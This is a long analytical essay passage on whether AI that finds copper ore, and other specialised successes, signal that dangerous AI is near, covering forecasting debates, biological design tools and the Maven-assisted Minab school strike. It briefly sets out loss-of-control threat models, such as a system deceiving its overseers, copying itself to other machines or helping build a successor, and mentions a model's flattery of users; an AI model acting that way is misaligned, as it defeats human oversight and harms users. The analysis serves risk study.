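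Radiologists kept their jobs partly because they do more than read scans. They also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. But the number of radiologists is a poor measure of what the software can do. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so even a perfect program would not have replaced the physician. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise. Machines haven't entirely taken over the task either. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University told Smithsonian Magazine that even a program more reliable than a skilled radiologist on certain images will make some mistakes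 that a person would not.

The radiology case is less reassuring about danger than about jobs. Payment rules and worries about liability make hospitals slow to hand work over to AI, but they would do little to slow someone who wanted to use it for an attack.

All three cases come from people who argued that others had been too optimistic. They show that experts can badly misjudge what a milestone means, but not how often this happens. To know that, we would also have to count the optimistic predictions that came true and the sceptical ones that failed.

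### What an ore-finding system lacks

Comparing the software with the kind of system people fear is a more direct way to judge the copper find. The right-hand column below describes a general-purpose system that could escape human control or carry out a major attack by itself.

| Property | Ore-finding software | System that could cause mass harm by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Scoring ground or choosing where to drill | Many unrelated tasks |
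| Transfer | Often poor, even from one region to another | Applies what it learned in one field to others |
| Acting over many steps | None in a mapping model; a drill planner chooses a series of actions from a short list | Carries out long plans, using actions that nobody listed for it |
| Modelling people | None | Predicts what people will believe and do |
| Writing software | None | Writes and runs programs, including ones that attack other computers |
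| Contributing to AI research | None | Helps to design and train more capable systems |

Ore-finding software lacks the last three properties, which matter a great deal for loss of control. A system needs some model of what its overseers believe to deceive them, and it has to be able to work with software to copy itself to other machines. If it could also do AI research, it could help to produce a more dangerous successor. Getting better at finding ore doesn't give the software any of these abilities.

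The drill planner most resembles a dangerous agent in acting over many steps. It estimates what a hole might reveal before choosing it, and a dangerous agent would also need to look ahead. But the planner models only rock, measurements and money. It could not deliberately mislead the geologists, because it has no representation of them and no action that would affect them.

Some prospecting teams also use language models to read old reports. These models can write software and answer questions about people, but they could do so before prospecting teams used them, so the discovery of copper is not the evidence for those abilities.

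This view is less reassuring about misuse, because a person can supply the abilities that a specialised system lacks. A program that designs poisons could help a user cause harm even if only the user understands people.

### Why the copper find is not reassuring either

An AI-assisted ore discovery is probably about as likely if dangerous AI is near as if it is decades away, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1. In both cases, mining companies want copper, have old drilling records and can afford computers, so some of them will probably find ore with the help of machine learning.

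PROSPECTOR made its successful prediction at Mount Tolman more than forty years ago, when catastrophic AI was certainly more than five years away. This is rough evidence that software can help find ore even when dangerous AI is far off.

The ratio may be slightly above 1, since cheaper computing and better training methods help both prospecting systems and general-purpose AI, but that would barely change anyone's estimate of how close dangerous AI is. AI's success at finding copper is therefore a bad argument that danger is near.

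It is just as bad to argue that danger is far away because AI is only a set of tools for tasks like finding copper. The find would support that conclusion only if ore-finding AI were less common when danger is near, and it is hard to see why it would be. A company training a general-purpose system in California does not stop a mining company from using a specialised one in Zambia.

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, partly because general intelligence requires fast, efficient learning, not just a large set of skills learned inefficiently. Chollet's distinction between skill and learning can't justify such confidence by itself. It implies that skill is weak evidence that a system is general, but not that skill is strong evidence that the system isn't. The essay also argues that current AI systems learn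 very slowly and that making them bigger won't help. That is relevant evidence, but it is about general-purpose systems, and prospecting models add nothing to it.

Inefficient learning is also an unreliable safeguard. If developers can train a system to play a video game well by using enough data, they may be able to train one to break into computer networks in the same way. A system could then contribute to a catastrophe without being intelligent in Chollet's sense.

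### When sceptics dismissed systems that did generalise

The main objection to this view is that its supporters have used the same reasoning against systems that turned out to be broad. Dreyfus listed translation between natural languages among the activities that were "totally intractable" for digital computers. Language models running on digital computers now translate and hold conversations. He was partly right about the method, since he said progress would require something very different from the programs of his day. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which fits neural networks better than hand-written rules. But he wrongly expected this to require an entirely different kind of computer.

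Mitchell's list of supposed first steps has a similar problem, because it includes both Deep Blue, which remained a chess machine, and GPT-3, an early member of the family of models behind ChatGPT. In 2019, Chollet compared the deep learning models of the time to the lookup table. He allowed that later methods based on deep learning might generalise better, and large language models are based on deep learning.

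These mistakes weaken the sceptics' argument as a general rule, but they give less reason to treat the copper find as evidence that dangerous AI is close. People could ask GPT-3 in plain words to attempt many different tasks and see how well it did. A prospecting model shows no such sign of breadth. We can partly check whether a system is a step towards generality, instead of relying on a slogan about trees and moons.

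Critics also accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever AI meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that chess was treated as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue won, and then mattered less. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) describes a more recent example in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. Less than a week after news broke that AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, a fellow researcher told him that AI was incapable of real creativity because it had never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis.

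Chollet gave a good reason to drop chess as a test of general intelligence. People had treated it as one because humans need general intelligence to play well, but Deep Blue showed that machines don't. Still, someone who finds a new excuse after every success can never learn anything from one. Skeptics can avoid this by saying in advance what success would count as evidence, as Chollet did in 2019 when he published ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory.

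### Where Chollet and Mitchell stand now

Chollet has changed his mind about some systems. In January 2025, in a passage quoted by Simon Willison, he wrote that a system that passes the first version of his test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and no longer relies purely on memorised skill. He added that a pass gives rather little information about how close the system is to human intelligence. According to the abstract of a talk he gave later that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text, "has plateaued on true generalization".

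A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI agents into simple video games without instructions. Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models struggled because they relied on memory and had never seen such games, whereas "a human is never lost". Scores on the test then rose steeply during 2026. Either the models have become better at coping with the unfamiliar, or their developers have found a way to train models for this particular skill as well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that Chollet's tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

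"I never would've dreamed it," Mitchell says of recent progress in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). About five years earlier, she had told the same interviewer that these machines didn't seem able to transfer their skill beyond the domain they were trained on. Asked whether that was still true, she pointed out that she had been describing a model built to play an Atari game. She isn't sure what transfer means for a language model that has been "trained on everything", since it may never meet a subject that is new to it.

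She still doubts that one success predicts another. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she writes that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. She cites a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. To a problem about how many kiwis a boy had picked, they added that five of them were a bit small. All the models did substantially worse on the altered problems.

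Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. If so, a foolish mistake is not reassuring either, because a model that miscounts kiwis could still be very good at finding security flaws.

Mitchell now wonders whether AI's success in mathematics means that machines are on their way to taking over other fields, or whether it is a narrow success like Deep Blue's in chess. Nobody knows how far the mathematical ability will carry over. But the two cases differ in at least one important way, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the OpenAI system that solved a well-known open problem in May 2026 as a general-purpose model.

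## The view that successes in many domains add up to a signal

Someone can agree that the copper find means very little and still be impressed by the range of things specialised AI can do, from playing Go and predicting protein structures to forecasting weather and finding ore, because weak evidence can accumulate. One observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 barely changes a 20% estimate, but twenty of them would multiply the odds by about three and raise the estimate to roughly 44%.

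Adding up successes across domains works only if they are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether dangerous AI was near, one success would not make the next more likely. Specialised successes are not independent in this sense, because cheaper chips help with all of them. After the first few, we should expect more, so later ones should change our estimate less.

Whether the successes add up to a signal depends on what they have in common. One argument is that general ability may be a huge collection of specialised abilities, so each new one brings AI closer to it. Another is that specialised systems use the same chips, methods, people and money as general-purpose ones. A third is that developers have to build less by hand with each new domain they enter.

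### A mind made of many tools

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether one AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. The posts appear, with a transcript of their live 2011 debate, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about what intelligence is made of. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture (its few most important design features) from its content (the many small pieces of knowledge and skill inside it). He thought intelligence came mostly from content. In the live debate, Yudkowsky pointed to his head and said that computers hadn't yet run "this algorithm". Hanson replied that Yudkowsky's head contained millions of algorithms, and that programmers were slowly putting more of them into laptops. He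 also compared a mind to a city, which works because a great many details fit together, so nobody can design a vastly better one in a flash of insight.

If Hanson is right, the share of human abilities that developers have reproduced is a natural measure of progress. He applied roughly this measure to Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to enter commonsense knowledge into a database by hand. Hanson admired the database's size, but it held such a small fraction of what people know that he saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

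Robin Hanson later asked experienced researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that in 2019 he still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century off. He suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of progress.

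Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, took a related view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to arrive as a growing range of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a component. Developing new AI services is also a task, and as researchers automate more of it, the range could grow until it covers nearly everything people do, without anyone building a single machine with goals of its own. On this view, automating a step of AI development counts for much more than automating the search for copper, because it speeds up the development of all later services.

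Either picture is hard to quantify. There is no agreed list of domains, and it isn't obvious whether finding nickel and finding copper count as separate ones. Developers also tend to start where data is plentiful or feedback is quick, so progress through the first half of the list may be little help in predicting how long the second half will take.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave the example of chimpanzees, whose brains are a lot like ours but who can't do 90% of a scientist's job. If general ability works like a phone number, developers could cover most of the domains and still have no general system, yet be only one step from building one.

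The parts also have to work together. A chess program, a protein model and an ore-finding model on the same computer are still three specialised systems. Something has to choose the right one for each problem and put the problem into a form it accepts. Language models can now do some of this by calling other programs as tools, which makes Drexler's picture more realistic than it looked in 2019. But that ability comes from the language model, and adding another specialised program does little to improve it.

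### The same chips, methods and money

Specialised and general-purpose AI systems draw on some of the same resources. Google designed AI chips called tensor processing units and has used them for both Go programs and language models. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a type of neural network they tested mainly on translation, and it became the basis of ChatGPT. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that made AlphaGo and AlphaFold, also works on Google's general-purpose models. A run of specialised successes could therefore be a sign that the resources for building general-purpose AI are getting better or more plentiful.

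This is a weak reason to watch ore discoveries, because people can look at most of the ingredients directly. Chip companies report their sales, and researchers publish many of their methods. Someone who already follows those sales and methods learns very little more from the discoveries.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Computing is cheap in 500 of 1,000 possible worlds and expensive in the other 500. Dangerous AI is near in 200 of the worlds with cheap computing and 50 of the others, or 25% overall. Software helps to find a big ore deposit in 90% of the worlds with cheap computing and 60% of the others. Within each group, that percentage is the same whether or not dangerous AI is near.

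Suppose a person who knows nothing about the price of computing hears that a specialised AI system has found ore. That leaves 450 possible worlds where computing is cheap and 300 where it is expensive. Dangerous AI is near in 180 of the first group and 30 of the second, so the person's estimate that it is near rises from 25% to 28%. A second success of the same kind, perhaps in weather forecasting, would raise it to about 31%. Further successes can't raise it above 40%, because they are only evidence that computing is cheap. Someone who had looked up the price would have known that already, started at 40%, and stayed there after every announcement.

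Successes in many domains do add up here, but only to what people could have learned at the start from the prices of the ingredients. A product adds more when it reveals something about the ingredients that outsiders couldn't see. A company may keep a new training method secret, or nobody may know how much ability a known method can produce until someone tries it. For example, nobody could have learned from chip sales whether a program could become superhuman at Go without studying human games.

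### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind answered that question in 2017, midway through a series of four systems. The series is the best example for tracking how much developers still have to build by hand.

The original AlphaGo had a lot of human help. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. A second network learned to estimate who was winning. Engineers also gave the program hand-designed features, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. The program chose each move by searching through possible continuations, using both networks to guide the search.

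AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used a single network. In each position, the network suggested moves and predicted the winner. A search then followed those suggestions several moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The program played whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the search's choices and its predictions closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search better, which produced better training examples. After three days and about 4.9 million games, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

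| System | Human input removed | Games | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Starting point | Go | Beat European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and hand-designed features | Go | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0; after 40 days of training, beat a stronger version 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017–18) | Tricks specific to Go, such as exploiting the board's symmetry | Go, chess, shogi | Against the chess program Stockfish, won 155 games of 1,000 and lost 6; won 91% against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero |
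| MuZero (2019–20) | The rules, when planning ahead | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record for average performance on the Atari games |

AlphaZero could look ahead because its programmers had told it exactly what position each move leads to. Such rules may not be readily available for an Atari game, so MuZero learned its own internal model. This model predicted only what MuZero needed for planning: good moves, the likely outcome and any points scored along the way.

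Even so, people did much of the work. DeepMind still had to tell MuZero which moves were legal in the current position, and the score came from the game. The program also had to train separately for each game, so a network that had mastered chess couldn't play Go. And all of these games allow millions of practice rounds with a clear result at the end, which a mining company drilling through a mile of rock can't get.

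In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes AlphaZero's learning algorithm from the program it produces. The finished program plays only one game, so it is as narrow as its critics say. The learning algorithm is broader, since it can master chess and shogi as well as Go, but it couldn't learn to invent rockets, because rocket design isn't a game it can play against itself a million times with a clear winner each time. People who disagree about whether such a system is narrow or general are often talking about different things. In this series, the learning algorithm got broader at each of the last two steps, while each finished player remained a specialist.

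### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky said he thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. He pointed out that Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge, and specialised components from many companies, to matter more than architecture, but AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. One laboratory had built it, with a simpler design than before, and Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years.

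Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that suits self-play. Hanson's supporters might therefore fall back on the claim that the real world is full of facts that an AI cannot learn quickly. Yudkowsky said that in that case they should write the assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outperformed people at a wide range of tasks. Software sorts lists far better than any person, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, predicts better than people in many fields. None of these tools had brought human-level AI close. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and doubted it was anywhere near the last that would be needed. Most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, so he thought the complexity of the broadest systems would be much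 better evidence of how close human-level AI is than the simplicity of one Go program. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a bigger jump than steady progress would produce, but no bigger than others in the past 70 years of computing.

Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero by itself was weak evidence. General-purpose AI came mostly from the transformer, not from teaching AlphaGo Zero more games. Google had published the transformer four months earlier, to much less public excitement, as a better way to translate English into German. Anyone then ranking specialised successes by how impressive they looked would have put Go well above translation.

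But Hanson's larger expectation has held up badly. One reader who leaned towards his side said they would change their mind if AI systems kept getting more capable over the long run without getting more complicated. Language models did roughly that. Developers used much the same basic recipe with more data and computing, and the same models learned to translate, write programs and answer medical questions, without a separate team building a component for each. Lenat's plan to type in the world's common sense proved unnecessary, because models could learn much of it from text. In 2011, Yudkowsky had imagined something like this, an AI that would take existing human knowledge off the internet. Hanson's estimate of a century or more now looks far too long.

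Yudkowsky's reading also had a weakness. He had stressed how little human knowledge AlphaGo Zero needed, but the general systems that followed needed an enormous amount, drawn from nearly everything people had put online. Several companies also have general-purpose systems of similar strength, so no single laboratory is far ahead of the others. Whether that could change abruptly is a separate question.

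Developers have since combined the two lines of research. They now improve language models by having them attempt maths and programming problems and rewarding answers that a computer confirms are correct. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's method, helped to reach a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Go programs therefore contributed to general-purpose AI, though in a way that neither man described in 2017.

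### Choosing the canaries in advance

If only a few specialised successes are strong evidence that dangerous AI is close, it would be useful to identify them beforehand. In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a list of "canaries", named after the birds miners used to warn them of bad air. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reproduces his article in full, with a critic's replies.

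Etzioni ruled out games. He gave the credit for AlphaGo's win to DeepMind's engineers, who had framed the problem and designed the solution, and noted that it takes years of work to carry success from one narrow challenge to the next. AlphaZero, he wrote, had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017. This was a little unfair, because DeepMind had already announced MuZero and its Atari results. He chose four other signs:

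- **Formulating learning problems.** An AI system decides what it needs to learn, gathers and labels the data, and sets its own targets.
- **Driving.** Cars drive themselves as well as people do, including in unusual situations.
- **Medicine.** An AI doctor interviews patients, weighs complications and consults colleagues, as well as reading scans.
- **Conversation.** An assistant such as Alexa holds a substantive discussion on a rich topic. When Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, it replied that it didn't know.

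Etzioni's warning signs are a better choice than a list of impressive results, because each covers a wide range of situations that developers can't prepare for one at a time. Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) reports that Etzioni told an interviewer in October 2020 that none of them had appeared. He also said that GPT-3 did not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He would make a supposedly intelligent program take the SAT, the American college entrance exam, before he would chat with it. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT.

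The warning sign about conversation clearly appeared with ChatGPT in late 2022 and the models that soon followed. The one about learning problems has mostly appeared too. Agents built on language models now propose machine-learning experiments, prepare the data, write the training code and interpret the results, though people usually still choose the overall aim.

Progress in driving is harder to judge. A sceptical comment under *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* reports that Waymo, Google's sister company, had 2,000 driverless cars in commercial service in the United States in August 2025. The commenter estimates that Waymo had at least one engineer for every two cars, and says that people had to step in for things as small as a branch sticking out into the street. If so, the cars work partly because of continuing human effort in each place, which is what Etzioni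 objected to in Go. The medical canary has also partly fallen. In 2024 Google reported that its AMIE system made more accurate diagnoses than primary-care doctors in text consultations with actors playing patients, but the actors could not present an illness that wasn't in the script.

Etzioni had promised "ample time" to prepare once a canary collapsed. His critic replied that this contradicted the whole idea, since he had chosen signs that meant human-level AI was not far off. Later events favour the critic. Less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, developers were adding safeguards to stop people using new models to make biological weapons. Anyone waiting for all four canaries to collapse would still have been waiting. Etzioni remains calm. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* (2026), he calls AI agents "power tools, but still tools", and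 complains that they can save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

### Mapping which abilities unlock others

Etzioni picked his canaries by judgement, but Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a procedure for choosing them in *Artificial Canaries*. Researchers ask experts from several fields what today's methods can't do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw a diagram in which an arrow from one milestone to another means progress on the first allows progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones that have many arrows leading out of them or lie on the only route to something important.

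As an illustration, they took limitations named by 25 experts in an earlier set of interviews and drew the arrows themselves. They came up with three candidates. The first was the ability to represent the separate elements of a situation in a form that can be recombined, which they expected to underlie both grammar and mathematical reasoning. The second was flexible memory, which should let a system keep learning as new information arrives. The third was the ability to reason about things a system can't see, such as another person's intentions.

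The procedure rightly focuses on what else a specialised success makes possible, but the illustration shows how hard the answer is to use. Language models became good at grammar and then at mathematics without anyone announcing that the first warning sign had appeared. The models may have developed such representations internally and nobody noticed at the time, or they may never have needed them, but in either case there was no warning. Memory may prove a better warning sign, since developers still generally fix a model's weights before releasing it, and continual learning has lagged behind other abilities.

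*Artificial Canaries* acknowledges most of these problems, including that the diagrams will contain mistakes, that some canaries may give very little notice, and that publishing a map of the crucial milestones could help developers reach them sooner. Cremer and Whittlestone still preferred false alarms to missed warnings, and thought a shared map would be better than each expert's private guess.

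### What another ore find would add

A prospecting success scores poorly on all of these measures. Another copper deposit adds no new domain to Hanson's list. It gives little information about chips or algorithms beyond what their makers have already published. On a diagram like Cremer and Whittlestone's, finding ore would have few arrows leading out of it, because few other abilities depend on it.

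A new discovery could still show how much people had to build by hand, which is worth checking whenever a company announces one. If KoBold's next deposit takes geologists as much preparation as Mingomba did, the company will have reused its method without making it broader.

A single model that worked across ore types and continents without modification would be a stronger signal than separate successes in many domains. Suppose a developer fixed a model's weights and gave it raw survey data from ten regions it had never seen, some with copper in sedimentary rock, others with nickel or gold. Nobody would add local hypotheses. The developer would publish the model's targets before anyone drilled, and geologists who knew each region would pick their own for comparison. If the model beat the geologists in most of the regions, it would have overcome the main weakness of today's systems, their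 poor transfer between regions. It would also have done so with few confirmed examples and expensive feedback, conditions under which AlphaZero's method is useless, so researchers in many other fields would want to know how it worked.

The model's abilities would still be limited to geology, so even this would be modest evidence about weapons or loss of control. If the result were one and a half times as likely when dangerous AI is near as when it is not, a 20% estimate that it is near would rise to about 27%. Finding one more copper deposit in the usual way would leave the estimate at about 20%.

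## The view that a specialised system can itself be dangerous

People who worry about AI are interested in an ore-finding model mainly as a possible clue to when a more general system will arrive. But some specialised systems might contribute to mass harm themselves. If so, someone who tracks only progress towards general intelligence is using the wrong measure of how close dangerous AI is.

### Harm without breadth

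*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, uses an analogy: "A toddler with a gun can still be deadly." It argues that a malicious expert who wanted a new biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological abilities, not AGI. It makes a similar point about large cyberattacks and about helping non-experts build a dirty bomb. If AI keeps improving unevenly, the essay predicts, the first risks to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

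On this view, harm depends on the domain and on what people do with the system. Suppose one model predicts where copper is and another predicts, equally accurately, how easily a virus will spread. Neither can do anything else, so they are equally far from general AI, but only the virus model could help someone start a pandemic. It could also help a health agency prevent one.

A success in a dangerous domain is therefore a different kind of evidence from a copper find. If a test proved that a specialised model could enable an attack that killed thousands of people, nobody would need to work out a likelihood ratio, because AI capable of a catastrophe would already exist, however narrow it was.

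Several of Transformer's examples are not specialised systems, though. It mentions GPT-4o, a general-purpose model whose flattery of users may have played a part in several suicides. The essay shows that one strong ability can be enough to cause harm, but it gives less reason to think that a system with that ability will have no others. Transformer also accepts that some risks, including loss of control, depend on AGI.

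### What a narrow system can learn to do

An exchange between two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, helps explain why loss of control is different. In 2019 Christiano had described a gradual catastrophe in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that are very good at achieving whatever is easy to measure. In this scenario, police forces suppress complaints and create a false sense of security, companies get better at manipulating their customers, and people eventually lose the ability to steer society.

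In early 2021 Ngo took this as a warning about narrow systems and objected that such systems couldn't do it. A system that learns by trial and error needs a lot of feedback, and it is hard to see how anyone could train one on whether a certain type of extortion leads to an arrest several months later. A police system that hid the true level of crime would have to stop surveys from revealing it and overcome people's objections. Ngo thought an AI system that could do all that would be a general agent with bad goals, which researchers were already worried about.

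Ngo gave the underlying reason in the AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). A system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but it needs to get more out of less information when it operates over long periods or in many different environments.

Christiano replied that he had meant AI that would understand the world in detail, not narrow systems. People would do the trial and error, keeping whichever systems got good results without knowing how they worked. He also thought that a model trained on tasks lasting three seconds, then thirty seconds, then five minutes might learn ways of planning that work over much longer periods. Ngo doubted this, since reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over a year.

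Ngo said that Facebook's news feed, in a weak sense, steers the future towards political polarisation. Christiano thought it does so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. Polarisation is a side effect of the feed, and improving the feed would not make it better at polarising people.

Ngo later withdrew his section on the slow catastrophe, so that scenario is not an example of disaster from narrow AI. He kept several others, in which narrow tools might help a small elite hold on to power indefinitely, make war between great powers more likely, or give people more destructive weapons. He also suspected that narrow systems could become very good at manipulating people, because there is plenty of data on how people respond, manipulating one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology hardly changes.

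These conditions are a useful guide to which dangerous skills a narrow system might learn. Biology meets some of them. Researchers have built large public databases of proteins and genes, and protein chemistry is the same in Zambia as in New South Wales, whereas the signs of a copper deposit differ. But feedback is slow, because somebody has to test the predictions in a laboratory.

### Specialised models in biology

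The best-known warning came from chemistry. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported using their drug-discovery software to look for harmful molecules instead of medicines. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The software was as specialised as any ore-finding model. However, the team made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted.

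Since then, most of the concern has been about biological tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe them as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. Some design proteins, and others predict how viruses will mutate. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* warns that malicious actors could use such tools to engineer viruses that evade immunity or cause pandemics. Scientists want the same tools for developing drugs and vaccines.

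RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have rated these tools in a Global Risk Index. According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, the index considers how much a tool's abilities would help with misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. Maturity and availability matter because a powerful model that only its inventors can get to work is less worrying than a slightly weaker one that anyone can download. The index doesn't name the tools assessed in its final round, presumably so that no one can use it to find tools to misuse, but this also makes the ratings hard for outsiders to check.

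Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have the potential for misuse. That is a large share, but it covers only the best tools and does not measure how likely anyone is to misuse them. Even among these tools, the other 77% do not raise the same concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, similarly focuses on tools that contribute materially to designing or engineering biological material or to planning experiments, and much less on those that classify samples or check their quality.

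Before a design could harm anyone, someone would have to make the organism or toxin, test whether it behaves as the model predicted, produce enough of it and release it. These steps require equipment, materials, time and laboratory skills that people learn mostly through practice. A person with an excellent design could fail at any step.

Specialised design tools pose a different risk from general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot might help a novice understand and carry out something that experts already know how to do, which would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. A design tool is of little use to a novice, but it might let an expert make something worse than any existing threat. In the slides *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) calls the specialised tools "a different threat surface" from language models. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks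 from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that they may pose greater risks than chatbots, which have had most of the attention.

Whether a system that helps novices is more dangerous than one that helps experts depends partly on how many malicious people are already experts. If very few are, the system that helps novices is more dangerous. The comparison is also getting harder, because general-purpose agents can now operate specialised tools for their users. The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers this combination, in which the agent plans the work and the biological tool supplies the design. An agent could make a specialised tool more dangerous even if nobody improves the tool.

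Nobody has good measurements of how much harm could result. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* notes that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand how much biological harm the most capable AI models might enable. The specialised tools made steady, incremental progress in the spring of 2026, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. People could learn more about this danger by tracking that progress directly than by estimating how far away AGI is.

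### Maven and the school at Minab

Specialised software has already helped militaries kill people. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to help them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number reached 13,000 by the end of the first month. Maven combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it helps commanders identify the most important targets and choose which weapons to use against them.

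One of the places hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and Klare puts it at over 170 people. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times reports that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, and that it had its own website by the time of the strike.

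Journalists have given several accounts of what went wrong:

- **A lost note.** An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.
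- **Human analysts.** In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials and others who blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. They said an internet search, or a closer look at satellite images, could have revealed the school.
- **Too much reliance on AI.** In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises their findings as flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline mentions only the last of these four.

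Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the people who blamed human analysts, because the site may have been in Maven's data only because people had put it there years earlier and never corrected the entry. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision.

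Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon's findings might settle whether it was, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. According to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, an officer had submitted a first version in April, and Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had held on to it since.

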